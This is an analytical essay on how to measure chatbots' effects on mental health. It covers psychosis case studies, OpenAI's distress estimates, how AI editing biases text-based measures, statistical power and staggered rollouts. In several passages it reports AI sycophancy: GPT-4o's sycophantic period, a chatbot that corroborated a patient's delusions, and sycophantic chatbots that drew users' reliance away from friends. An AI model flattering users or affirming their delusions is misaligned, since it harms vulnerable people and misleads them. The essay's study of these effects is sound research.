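In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They searched notes from December 2022 to mid-April 2026 for AI-related words and kept only patients diagnosed with psychosis, in which people lose touch with reality through delusions or hallucinations. After reading the notes, they identified 73 patients. In 28 of them, chatbot use seemed to have made the psychosis worse. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no record of using a chatbot, and the remaining 17 had used one for ordinary purposes such as finding recipes.

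For 24 of the 28 patients in the first group, clinicians documented the chatbot use after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The months after the release make up 57% of the study period, so about 16 cases would be expected in them if the rate were constant. At that constant rate, 24 or more would occur by chance in about one in 800 studies. Bergson and colleagues point out that GPT-4o was known to be sycophantic, but say their design can't establish causation.

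We shouldn't expect cases to arrive at a constant rate, because ChatGPT had about nine times as many weekly users in February 2026 as in 2023. If each user was equally likely to end up in these notes throughout the study, we would expect 24 or 25 of the 28 cases to fall after GPT-4o's release, based on straight lines drawn between OpenAI's published user counts. Growth in use could therefore explain the timing even if GPT-4o was no more dangerous than earlier models, though 28 cases are too few to rule out that it was more dangerous.

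Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark, covering September 2022 to June 2025, for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings. They found 181 notes about 126 patients, and such notes became more common over time. For 38 patients, the notes described possible harm, including delusions in 11 and suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. For 32 patients, chatbots seemed to have been useful, for instance as company or for understanding symptoms.

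The Danish rate of harm, about 7 per 10,000 patients, is more than five times Vanderbilt's 1.3. Much of this gap arises because the Danish study also counted problems such as eating disorders and compulsions. Counting only delusions brings the Danish rate down to 2 per 10,000.

### More harm, more use or more questions?

The number of patients whose notes describe harm depends on four things:

recorded cases = patients × share who use chatbots × share of users harmed × share of harms recorded

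In this invented example, a hospital has 50,000 psychiatric patients, and recorded cases rise from 5 to 20 a year:

| | Use chatbots | Users harmed | Harms recorded | Recorded cases | True cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10% | 1% | 10% | 5 | 50 |
| Later, if more patients use chatbots | 40% | 1% | 10% | 20 | 200 |
| Later, if chatbots become more harmful | 10% | 4% | 10% | 20 | 200 |
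| Later, if clinicians ask more often | 10% | 1% | 40% | 20 | 50 |

An analyst who sees only the recorded cases can't tell the last three rows apart. Knowing how many psychiatric patients use chatbots for their mental health would help, but *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* reports that there are hardly any estimates.

Clinicians are almost certainly recording a larger share of cases of chatbot-related harm. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard says that part of the Danish increase is probably due to greater awareness among staff. He also thinks that most cases still go unrecorded. He is probably right, since neither hospital system routinely asked patients about chatbots, but underrecording makes the trend harder to interpret. If clinicians initially record one case in ten, better recording could raise the count tenfold even if the true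 number of cases stays the same.

The share of cases recorded is likely to keep rising. A 2026 case report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, urges clinicians to consider asking which chatbots their patients use, how often and for what. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* gives them a structured way to ask, and Bergson and colleagues also recommend asking routinely. Routine questions would be good for patients, but a hospital that introduced them would see recorded cases jump that month.

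Recording habits may also affect which patients appear to be at risk. In the Vanderbilt study, 17 of the 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 who used chatbots for ordinary purposes. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in the early stages of psychosis may be especially vulnerable. That is plausible, but the difference could also arise because doctors tend to take a fuller history from a new patient than from someone they have treated for years.

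One partial check is to compare clinicians' mentions of harmful chatbot use with their mentions of harmless use. If more patients use chatbots, or clinicians write about them more often, both should rise in proportion. A rise in the harmful share would suggest more harm per user. The check fails if clinicians become more alert to harm in particular, as they might after reading about lawsuits.

### A category that did not exist before

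Even with more thorough notes, chatbot-related psychosis would have no useful baseline. Almost nobody could have had it before 2022, so the expected number of cases without the launch is close to zero, and nearly every case looks like an effect of the launch.

*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use chatbots, calls "AI-associated psychosis" a descriptive term rather than an established diagnosis. Delusions often involve the technology of their time. A man who believes in 2025 that ChatGPT is sending him secret messages might have believed the same about his television in 1995.

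Suppose a hospital admitted 1,000 people with psychosis each year before the launch, and in the year after it, 30 of the people admitted have delusions that involve a chatbot. Total admissions stay at 1,000 if all 30 would have become ill anyway, and rise to 1,030 if none would have. The count of chatbot cases is 30 either way, so the useful series is all admissions for psychosis, which hospitals were already recording before ChatGPT.

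Total admissions can miss people whose existing illness got worse, which may be the more common harm. Bergson and colleagues judged that the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases and had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only 3. Researchers would also need to look at readmissions and length of stay.

### What OpenAI's percentages measure

OpenAI can look for distress in the conversations themselves. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week about 0.07% of active users show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

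OpenAI produces such figures by writing detailed guides to what counts as a sensitive conversation, asking outside experts to review the guides, and using software to flag conversations that match them. The flags are not diagnoses, and they don't show that ChatGPT caused the distress.

As with the software that scanned Reddit posts for distress, many of the flags may be false alarms. The share of users flagged is:

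flagged share = recall × true share + false-alarm rate × (1 − true share)

Recall is the proportion of true cases that the software catches. OpenAI's post says the company has to accept some false alarms to get useful recall, but it doesn't say how many. With invented rates, three versions of the software could give very different results for the same users:

| Version | True share | Recall | False-alarm rate | Flagged share |
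|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.05% | 80% | 0.03% | 0.07% |
| More sensitive | 0.05% | 95% | 0.06% | 0.11% |
| Stricter | 0.05% | 60% | 0.01% | 0.04% |

If OpenAI replaced the original version with the more sensitive one, the flagged share would rise by more than half even if nobody's condition had changed. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly affect its numbers, and that future figures may not be comparable with these.

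The share of users flagged each week can also change while the software stays the same. Suppose the software wrongly flags one conversation in 50,000. If the average user has 15 conversations a week, it would wrongly flag 0.03% of users each week. If that average rose to 30, it would wrongly flag 0.06%.

A new chatbot model can change what people write, too. A model that gently asks whether someone is thinking about suicide may get more explicit answers than one that changes the subject, so better care could look like more distress. If users find a model cold and take their troubles elsewhere, distress could appear to fall. A fall in flagged conversations after an update could therefore mean that people feel better or that they have stopped confiding in ChatGPT.

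OpenAI's figures have no baseline either. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that in early 2025 the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The 0.07% came from a sample that its staff analysed after releasing GPT-5 that August. By then GPT-4o's most sycophantic period was over, so the figure can't show whether distress was more common during that period.

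Two later OpenAI posts give no new estimate of how many users are in distress. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), from February, describes new tests. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), from May, explains that ChatGPT can now recognise danger from hints spread across several conversations. If OpenAI used similar methods for its next estimate, it would find people whom the 2025 method had missed.

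Bergson and colleagues' figure of 0.013% measures something different from OpenAI's figure, although they write that the two converge. Theirs is the share of psychiatric patients whose notes described a worsening linked to a chatbot at any time in 40 months, while OpenAI's is the share of all users who showed possible signs of illness in a single week, whatever the cause.

### When AI changes the words

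Old posts on public forums still exist, so researchers can apply the same software to posts from 2019 and 2026. But the way people write about the same feelings may have changed between those years. Posting habits change, as the shrinking share of programming posts on r/ChatGPT showed, and many people now use AI to draft or edit what they write.

The clearest evidence that writing has changed comes from science. In *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, Hubarava and Ineichen (2026) ran a segmented regression on the abstracts of 638,937 preprints (papers posted before peer review), with November 2022 as the interruption. They measured reading difficulty in school grades, using a standard formula. The difficulty of AI research abstracts rose by an extra 0.54 grades a year, or about 1.6 grades after three years, mostly because words got longer. In medicine the extra rise was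 0.17 grades a year.

There were often changes at earlier placebo dates too, because scientific prose was already drifting. But in 19 of 20 comparisons, the change in slope was largest at November 2022. Hubarava and Ineichen don't attribute the changes to language models and mention machine translation and new editorial practices as other possible causes.

The changes also differed in shape and direction. Use of the word "delve" rose sharply and then fell, so its estimated slope change was not significant. Relative to the old trend, cautious expressions became rarer in three of the four groups of papers but more common in the fourth, medicine. A researcher therefore couldn't remove AI's influence on writing by subtracting one steady trend.

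AI editing can change personal writing too. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had three language models rewrite 300 personal stories, some of them from Reddit. All three used words such as "I" and "me" less often than the original stories did, and replaced informal phrasing with more polished prose. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice made these changes about a third smaller but didn't alter their direction.

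*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared how students and language models revised the same 86 essays, which the students wrote in 2021. The models added both positive and negative emotional language, while the students' own revisions changed the essays less and in more varied ways.

This may affect measures of distress, but neither study tested software that detects distress. The direction of any error is uncertain. AI-edited posts would score lower for depression on software that uses frequent "I" as a sign of it, but might score higher on software that counts negative words.

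The nearest thing to a direct test is a study of doctors' notes from about 20,000 annual check-ups in Massachusetts, *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (Castro, McCoy and colleagues, 2026). In some check-ups, an AI scribe listened to the visit and wrote the note. The researchers matched these visits with those of similar patients whose doctors had no scribe, then used one language model to score the symptoms described in every note from 0 to 10. Patients had also filled in the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire.

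| | AI scribe | No scribe, same period |
|---|---|---|
| Average PHQ-9 score | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Negative emotional symptoms, scored from the note | 2.05 | 1.57 |
| Visits with a depression diagnosis code | 9% | 12% |
| Visits with an antidepressant prescription | 5% | 6% |

The patients reported the same level of depression, but the notes written by AI scored about 30% higher for negative symptoms, and doctors recorded about a quarter fewer depression diagnoses. If a hospital switched to AI scribes, a study of its notes could find that mental health had worsened, while a study of its diagnosis codes could find that it had improved. The scribe study wasn't randomised, so some of the difference may come from the doctors who chose to use a scribe, or from their patients. The difference in prescriptions was not statistically significant.

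For forum posts, the size of the error would depend on how often people use AI to write them. Suppose software flags 10% of posts as anxious when people write without help, and would flag 12% of the same posts after AI editing. If people went from never using AI to using it for one post in five, the flagged share would rise to 10.4%.

A gradual shift of this kind matters little over 14 days, the follow-up period in the study of disrupted AI companions. But some members of those forums may have written their posts with their companion's help. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, they would have lost their companion and started writing with a different model on the same day, so some of the apparent change in mood could come from the new model's style.

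### Keeping the measure fixed

The simplest protection is a questionnaire that doesn't change. The PHQ-9 has the same nine questions as it did before ChatGPT, and its scoring doesn't depend on how well anyone writes. It works best when researchers also ask the questions the same way each time, such as by telephone. This removes the errors that come from notes and software, but chatbots can still affect the answers, since someone who has talked through their symptoms with one may be quicker to recognise them on a form.

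When the data are text, researchers can score old and new material with one version of the software. OpenAI did this for its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). It wrote new tests of how ChatGPT responds to users with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, then ran them on the October 2025 model and also on the August one, which provided a baseline. The share of acceptable answers rose from 27% to 93%. The improvement is probably exaggerated, because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models had handled badly, and almost any different model would do better on those.

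OpenAI could apply the same idea to its users by running its current software on any conversations from 2023 and 2024 that it still has. That would give earlier figures to compare with the 0.07%, but it would not correct for changes in how people write. Castro and colleagues scored every note with the same model, and that did not correct for the change in writing that came with AI scribes.

If a company has to replace the software it uses to detect distress, it can run both versions for a while. Suppose the old version flags 0.07% of users and the new one flags 0.11% of the same users. A year later the new version flags 0.12%. Distress would appear to have risen by 71% if the company compared 0.12% with the original 0.07%, but the rise measured with the new version alone is only 9%.

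Keeping one version forever isn't a solution either, because language changes. For example, Dai and colleagues' list of themes from March 2023 missed the later growth in posts about ChatGPT as a therapist. Trained readers can check for such problems by classifying a new random sample every year, but rare conditions require very large samples. If 0.05% of users are in distress, a sample of 100,000 would contain about 50 distressed users, and chance alone could move that number by 14 either way.

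The last option is to use outcomes that people record for reasons unrelated to AI, such as deaths, hospital admissions and prescriptions. Diagnosis codes are less reliable than they look, because recording can change when a hospital introduces new software. *Clinical evaluation of MiADE* studied software that suggests diagnoses while a doctor writes. The average number of problems or diagnoses recorded per outpatient visit rose by 36% after the software was introduced, from 0.67 to 0.90, even though only 14 of the outpatient doctors received any suggestions. A researcher who relies on codes should find out when each hospital introduced AI scribes or similar tools, and check whether the outcome jumped on those dates.

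## How large must a harm be before population data show it?

Death records are among the measures that chatbots are least likely to distort, but they cover everyone, including the many people chatbots don't affect. A severe harm to a small group may therefore barely change the total number of deaths. A short formula gives the size of this dilution.

### The dilution formula

Take N people whose average yearly risk of suicide would be r without chatbots, so that N × r of them would die. A share p of them use chatbots heavily. Even without a chatbot these people would have b times the average risk, so they would account for p × b × N × r of the deaths. If heavy use multiplies their risk by RR (the relative risk), it adds RR − 1 times that number. Dividing the added deaths by the original total removes N and r:

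proportional rise = p × b × (RR − 1)

The United States had 48,824 suicides in 2024. As an invented example, suppose that this is the yearly number without any effect of chatbots, and that 0.5% of Americans (about 1.7 million people) use chatbots heavily. Suppose also that these users start at four times the average suicide risk, and that heavy use raises their risk by 50%. The national number of suicides would then rise by 0.005 × 4 × 0.5 = 0.01, or 1%. Suicides among heavy users would go from about 980 a year to 1,470, an increase of about 490.

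Analysts can easily overlook heavy users' starting risk, b, which is probably above average because distress leads some people to use chatbots more. An analyst who assumed average risk would expect about 120 extra deaths instead of 490.

A small exposed group is also realistic, at least for emotional use. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used software to search more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for emotional content, such as affectionate language or requests for support. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of it.

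### Would anyone notice 490 extra deaths?

If suicides were independent events, chance alone would move the yearly total by about 221 in a typical year (the square root of 48,824), or 0.45%. With no other uncertainty, a study would detect a 1% rise about 60% of the time. But the analyst has to forecast the total, and forecasts are much less accurate than that. At the 14 placebo launch dates described earlier, forecasts of the suicide rate missed by about 2.5% on average, which corresponds to a standard error of roughly 3%. Combining the two gives:

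- Standard error: √(0.45² + 3²) = 3.03%
- 95% margin: 1.96 × 3.03% = 5.9%

Suicides would therefore have to differ from the forecast by about 6%, or 2,900 deaths, before the difference stood out. In the example, heavy use would have to quadruple the users' risk to cause that many deaths.

Even a harm of 2,900 deaths would be missed about half the time, because the forecast is as likely to be too high as too low. A study's statistical power is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. Reaching 80% requires an effect of about 2.8 standard errors, which here is 8.5%, or roughly 4,100 deaths a year.

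If chatbots caused 490 deaths, a study would have only about a 6% chance of finding a statistically significant change (its power), compared with 5% if they caused none. Any significant estimate would be a change of at least 2,900 deaths, about six times the true number, and about one in six of these estimates would wrongly indicate that chatbots had prevented deaths.

The result depends heavily on the inputs, and nobody knows their true values. These combinations are all invented, except that 52% is the share of Americans who use a chatbot weekly:

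| Who is affected | Share of population | Starting risk (average = 1) | Increase in their risk | Rise in all suicides | Extra deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 0.5% | 4 | 50% | 1% | 490 |
| People in crisis | 0.05% | 40 | 50% | 1% | 490 |
| Six times as many heavy users | 3% | 4 | 50% | 6% | 2,900 |
| All weekly users, slightly | 52% | 1 | 2% | 1% | 510 |
| All weekly users, more strongly | 52% | 1 | 12% | 6% | 3,000 |

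About 500 extra deaths could mean that chatbots greatly raise the risk of death for 170,000 people in crisis or raise it very slightly for half the country. The national total would be the same in both cases, although the first would call for better handling of crises and the second for changes to the whole product.

### When benefits hide harm

Chatbots may also prevent suicides, for example by persuading someone to call a crisis line. With several groups of users, the rise in the total is the sum of p × b × (RR − 1) over the groups, and any group that benefits contributes a negative term.

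Suppose heavy users, 0.5% of the population, are harmed as before, which adds 490 deaths. Suppose also that the other weekly users, 51.5% of the population, start at average risk and chatbots lower it by 2%, which prevents about 500 deaths. The total then falls by roughly ten, even though chatbots have caused 490 deaths.

Near zero is the right answer for someone who wants to know the net effect on the population. But it is a poor guide to whether the product needs fixing, because a company might be able to stop the harmful conversations and keep the helpful ones.

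In the survey of 1,131 Character.AI users described earlier, wellbeing was higher among intensive users but lower among people seeking companionship. This gives some reason to expect opposite effects in different users, although selection could explain either association.

### A small effect on many people

Dilution works more simply for an average score on a survey. If non-users are unaffected, then:

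change in the average = share of people who use chatbots × average change per user

Suppose chatbots make weekly users lonelier by 0.10 standard deviations, about the difference that Zhao and colleagues found when people gave up chatbots for two weeks. With 52% of people using them, the population average would rise by 0.052 standard deviations. Fang and colleagues report that participants in the four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI began with an average loneliness of 2.22 on a scale from 1 to 4, with a standard deviation of 0.77. On that scale, the population average would rise by 0.04 points, from 2.22 to 2.26.

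A survey would need about 5,800 people before the launch and 5,800 after it to detect a rise of 0.04 points with 80% power, which is feasible for a national statistics office. But that calculation accounts only for chance differences in who answers. If the survey average typically misses its forecast by 0.03 points for other reasons, the margin of error is about 0.06 points, and the survey can't reliably detect a rise of 0.04 no matter how many people answer.

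A change that small can still matter. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve and 10% of adults are above a threshold for severe loneliness, making half of all adults lonelier by 0.10 standard deviations would raise that share to nearly 11%. That is almost 10,000 more people per million adults.

### What effects have experiments found?

Few randomised trials compare a chatbot with no chatbot. Besides the trial by Zhao and colleagues, three small ones are relevant:

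- UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial in which first-year students texted a supportive chatbot called Sam, texted another student, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry each day.
- Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, asked people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to the companion app Replika or playing word games.
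- Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, compared three weeks of conversations with ChatGPT, a therapy app, or neither.

The table gives their main results, along with those of the student wellbeing app mentioned in the first section. SD stands for standard deviations.

| Trial | People | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
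| Zhao and colleagues | 625 | 14 days without AI, against one day | Loneliness 0.10 SD lower without AI |
| UBC | 296 | Chatbot, against a journal | No difference in loneliness |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | Replika, against word games | No significant difference in loneliness or social health |
| Kuta and colleagues | 147 | ChatGPT, against nothing | PHQ-9 depression 0.44 SD lower with ChatGPT |
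| *AI for Proactive Mental Health* | 486 | Wellbeing app, against a waiting list | Positive mood 0.33 SD higher with the app after six weeks, no significant change in depression or anxiety |

The largest effect, a benefit, is also among the least certain. In the trial by Kuta and colleagues, only 60 people used ChatGPT and 43 had no intervention, so the true difference could plausibly be from 0.1 to 0.8 SD. On a second depression scale, the difference was only 0.12 SD and not significant. Participants also knew which group they were in, and people who expect a chatbot to help may report fewer symptoms. The wellbeing app was designed to encourage contact with other people, which ordinary chatbots may not do. Some of the researchers work for the app's developer.

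The trials that found no difference can't rule out modest harm. With about 100 people in each group, a comparison of final scores has at least 80% power only for differences of around 0.4 SD or more. Adjusting for starting scores increases power, but an effect of 0.1 SD would still be easy to miss. In the UBC trial, the chatbot reduced negative mood, and the researchers caution that their results don't show that chatbots make people lonelier.

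Zhao and colleagues planned their trial to detect an effect of 0.3 SD and found one of about 0.1 SD. The p-value implies a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.19 SD. Two weeks after the trial ended, the difference was 0.16 SD, although only 442 people answered that survey. This makes a purely momentary effect less likely, but the size of the effect is still uncertain.

### Trials in which everyone used a chatbot

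Larger trials have mostly compared one way of using a chatbot with another. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, all 981 participants used ChatGPT. Loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but without a group that used no chatbot, the researchers could not rule out the holidays or the season as the cause. Longer daily use was associated with greater loneliness, but the length of use was not randomised. Most participants did little beyond the required five minutes a day, averaging 5.3 minutes, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

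In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal calculations to make it either seek a relationship with the user or avoid one. Emotional health differed by 0.00 SD between people given the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05). People assigned to emotional topics ended up 0.06 SD worse off than people assigned to politics. In a separate study, people who had only one conversation in the month had about the same emotional health as those who discussed emotional topics daily. That suggests the emotional conversations did no harm overall, but the researchers had not randomised people between the two studies.

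Kirk and colleagues looked for people who increasingly missed the chatbot when conversations ended even as they enjoyed it less. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person showed this pattern. The pattern isn't a diagnosis of addiction, but an average wellbeing score can miss this kind of change.

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, checked for individual harm more directly. They gave 2,302 British adults a single 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o about either a personal problem or a hobby. People who discussed a problem felt 0.09 SD worse immediately afterwards than people who discussed a hobby. Two to three weeks later the difference was only 0.02 SD, and its interval included zero. About 6% to 8% of people in every group had become clearly more depressed or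 anxious by then, so discussing problems didn't seem to raise the rate. However, only one of the nine groups discussed hobbies. If the groups were equal in size, it had about 250 people, and the trial could have missed a rise from 7% to 10%.

Comparing chatbots is useful for judging a new version. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) found that after three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot, people were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. Most people also preferred it when given a choice, so user ratings may be a bad way to detect this effect.

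### From trials to a country

Together, the better trials suggest that a few weeks of ordinary chatbot use changes average wellbeing by at most about 0.1 SD in either direction. Suppose half the adults in the invented country use chatbots and their depression scores rise by that much. If the scores follow a bell curve, which is only roughly true of the PHQ-9, the share of adults with depression would rise by about 1.1 percentage points. That exceeds both margins calculated earlier, 0.35 points for independent errors and 0.61 for strongly autocorrelated ones. An effect of 0.05 SD would raise the share by about half a point, which exceeds only the narrower margin.

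A good monthly survey could therefore detect average effects that most trials are too small to find, provided that the old trend would have continued without the rollout. It could do so because so many people use chatbots. If an effect of 0.1 SD were limited to 1% of adults, depression would rise by about 0.02 points, far too little to detect.

Trials also can't supply the relative risk of suicide used in the dilution formula. Kuta and colleagues excluded people in psychiatric treatment. Luettgau and colleagues used software to block potentially harmful replies, which would otherwise have reached 22 participants. Both precautions were sensible, but they removed the situations in which severe harm is most likely.

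A trial would need about 143,000 heavy users in each of two groups, followed for a year, to detect the 50% increase in the first example. Only a chatbot company could run a trial that large, perhaps by delaying a new model for randomly chosen users.

### How long must the series be?

The usual advice is to collect 50 to 100 observations. Beard, Brown and Shahab (2025), in *Sample size requirements to evaluate policies in addiction research*, criticise such rules for ignoring how noisy the data are and how large an effect the researchers hope to find. They recommend simulating many series that contain a known effect, analysing each one, and counting how often the analysis detects it. Researchers rarely report power calculations for interrupted time series, so readers often can't tell whether a study that found no effect had a reasonable chance of detecting one.

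Linden (2025), in *A Comprehensive Simulation Study to Evaluate the Effect Size and Study Length*, simulated 10,000 series for each combination of length, autocorrelation and effect. With an autocorrelation of 0.5 and the event halfway through, 20 time periods gave 80% power to detect a level change of 30%, and 50 periods gave the same power for a change of 25%. Going from 20 to 50 periods reduced the smallest detectable slope change much more, by 70%. Longer series are therefore especially useful for studying products that spread gradually.

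These percentages don't apply directly to other series, because they depend on the noise. In Linden's simulations, each period's new random noise was 10% of the baseline level, so a 25% jump was 2.5 times the noise. In the invented depression survey, with the same autocorrelation, a jump 2.5 times the noise would be about 0.9 percentage points.

The length of a series is the number of time periods in it. A yearly series with five years before a launch and five after has ten observations, even if it covers 300 million people. Linden's simulations with ten periods gave unreliable estimates.

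*The performance of interrupted time series designs*, a simulation study prompted by pandemic school closures, reaches a more hopeful conclusion, that the method can work well with few time points. The two results are compatible, because a large effect can be detected with few observations if the series has little noise. According to the study, the method runs into difficulties when there are several interventions or the trend is curved, and both are likely in data on chatbots and wellbeing.

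For counts such as suicides, the power to detect a change also depends on the statistical model. *Simulation-based power and sample size calculation for designing interrupted time series analyses* compares a Poisson model, in which counts vary only as much as chance predicts, with a negative binomial model, which allows more variation. The effect of series length on power differed between the two models. Power also depended heavily on whether the analyst tested for a level change, a slope change or both.

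All such calculations describe a best case, because they assume that the old trend would have continued.

### Looking at narrower groups

One way to reduce dilution is to study a group in which more people use chatbots heavily. Suppose that 300 of the 490 extra deaths are among people aged 15 to 34, and 100 are among those aged 10 to 17. The table uses approximate yearly totals from the studies of 988 and *13 Reasons Why*, and again assumes a forecast error of 3%:

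| Age group | Suicides a year | Extra deaths | Rise | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 48,824 | 490 | 1.0% | 5.9% |
| 15–34 | 14,200 | 300 | 2.1% | 6.1% |
| 10–17 | 1,800 | 100 | 5.6% | 7.5% |

The rise in the youngest group is nearly six times as large as the rise in the whole population, while the margin is only slightly wider. The rise would still be smaller than the margin, but a somewhat larger harm would exceed it. Separate series can also reveal effects that cancel out in the total, such as harm to teenagers alongside benefit to older adults.

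The forecast error may well be larger than 3% in a narrower group, though. *US suicide rate declines 2%* (Becker's Behavioral Health) reports that the rate among 15- to 34-year-olds fell by 4% between 2023 and 2024, twice as fast as the national rate. Among Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders it fell by 25%. In a group with 100 suicides a year, chance alone could produce a change of up to 28% from one year to the next, so a 25% fall in a group of that size may be due to chance.

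Testing many groups also produces false alarms. An analyst who tests 20 independent groups, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of at least one. To bring the overall risk back to about 5%, each result would have to be about 3 standard errors from the forecast instead of 2, which loses much of the sensitivity gained by studying narrower groups. Naming one or two groups before looking at the data is better. For example, Bridge and colleagues predicted that suicides would rise among girls after *13 Reasons Why* but found a rise among boys instead, which was weaker evidence than the predicted rise would have been.

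Age is also a crude guide to who uses chatbots heavily. Even if 5% of teenagers were heavy users, ten times the share in the first example, the other 95% would still dilute the effect. A company could use its own records to follow heavy users separately, but that would bring back the problem of selection.

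## How could a rollout be designed so that its effect on wellbeing can be measured?

A company can avoid many of these problems by giving people access at different times, so that those still waiting can be compared with those who have it. Facebook did this in its early years, partly because its servers could not handle everyone at once. Researchers later used the delays to estimate Facebook's effect on students' mental health.

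### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook started at Harvard in February 2004 and opened to the public in September 2006. In between, it admitted one group of colleges after another, and students needed a college email address to join. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) worked out when 775 colleges gained access, mostly from archived copies of Facebook's front page. They combined these dates with more than 430,000 responses to a student health survey that asked the same questions from 2000 to 2008.

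Leaving out some detail, their model was:

Y = a(g) + d(t) + β·F(g,t) + e

Y is a student's score on an index of poor mental health. Colleges that gained access to Facebook in the same semester form a group, g, with its own usual score, a(g), and d(t) is whatever changed for all students by survey t. F changes from 0 to 1 when Facebook reaches the group, so β is Facebook's effect on the score.

In their preferred version, which gives every college its own level, the index rose by 0.085 standard deviations (95% interval about 0.02 to 0.15). They calculate that this is equivalent to the share of students with depression on the PHQ-9 rising from 25% to 27%.

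The survey didn't record who used Facebook, so the estimate includes the roughly 15% of students who had not joined. Including them helps measure the effect on a whole population, because it captures any harm to those whose friends had moved online. Non-users probably don't account for the result, since their mental health would have had to worsen by an implausible 0.57 standard deviations.

### What does staggered access add?

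In this invented example, a recession raises depression by 0.3 percentage points everywhere from period 2, and a chatbot adds 0.2 points wherever people have it:

| Share with depression (%) | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, access from period 2 | 12.0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Group B, access from period 3 | 13.0 | 13.3 | 13.5 |

In period 2, group B is the control, and subtracting its rise of 0.3 points from group A's rise of 0.5 gives the correct effect, 0.2. In period 3, group B gains access and rises by 0.2 while group A stays level, so the estimate is again 0.2. Something other than the chatbot could explain both results only if it reached group A first and group B one period later.

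The comparison in period 3 is less reliable because group A already has the chatbot. If the harm grew with time and group A rose by another 0.2 points, both groups would rise equally and the estimate would be zero. A standard regression combines both kinds of comparison. Braghieri and colleagues therefore also used newer methods that compare colleges only with others still waiting for Facebook. They found harm that grew over time, but could track it for only about two semesters because every college soon had Facebook.

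Staggering still relies on the assumption that the groups would have changed in parallel without the product. The groups still waiting also mustn't have access to the product or a close substitute. Early Facebook met this condition unusually well, because it had few rivals and students couldn't join before their college did, whereas people waiting for a new chatbot can use a competitor's.

### Harvard and the community colleges

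Facebook launched at selective universities first rather than in random order, and students there already reported worse mental health. Eckles points out in *thefacebook and mental health trends* that this gap between the first and last groups was about as large as the estimated effect of Facebook. Without the first group, the estimate falls to 0.059 and its interval includes zero. Leaving out the last group also makes the result non-significant. The finding therefore depends on comparing students at places like Harvard and Duke with students at community colleges, and assuming that their mental health would have changed by the same amount without Facebook.

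Braghieri and colleagues replied that leaving out the first group could make the estimate too low, because those students had used Facebook the longest and the harm seemed greater among students at higher risk of mental illness. Eckles answered that if the first group was at higher risk, there is more reason to doubt that it would have followed the same trend as the others.

Both sides accept that the drop from 0.085 to 0.059 could easily be chance, so it doesn't refute the finding. But the 430,000 responses provide less information than such a large sample normally would, because the colleges fall into only four groups. A comparison within colleges gives the finding some support. Students who had been exposed to Facebook for longer reported worse mental health than others surveyed in the same semester. This comparison assumes that the usual differences between year groups would have stayed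 the same without Facebook, but not that mental health would have followed parallel trends at different colleges. Most of this dispute would not have arisen if Facebook had randomized the order in which colleges got access.

### An AI writing tool on Change.org

*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* studied a staggered release of generative AI. In October 2023 the petition website Change.org gave all users in the United States, Britain and Canada a tool that drafts a petition from a short description. Australians got it in late December. Between those dates, access to the tool made the typical petition about 55 words longer, according to the study's November 2025 version. The share of petitions that reached ten signatures fell by 4.7 percentage points relative to Australia (95% interval 1.6 to 7.7).

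The researchers also used an interrupted time series, but only for the number of people writing petitions. That number had followed a different trend in Australia before the launch, so they couldn't simply compare the countries. Using a Bayesian structural model, they estimated 354 fewer writers than forecast, with an interval from 2,167 fewer to 1,263 more. They didn't report both methods for the same outcome, so we can't tell whether the methods agree.

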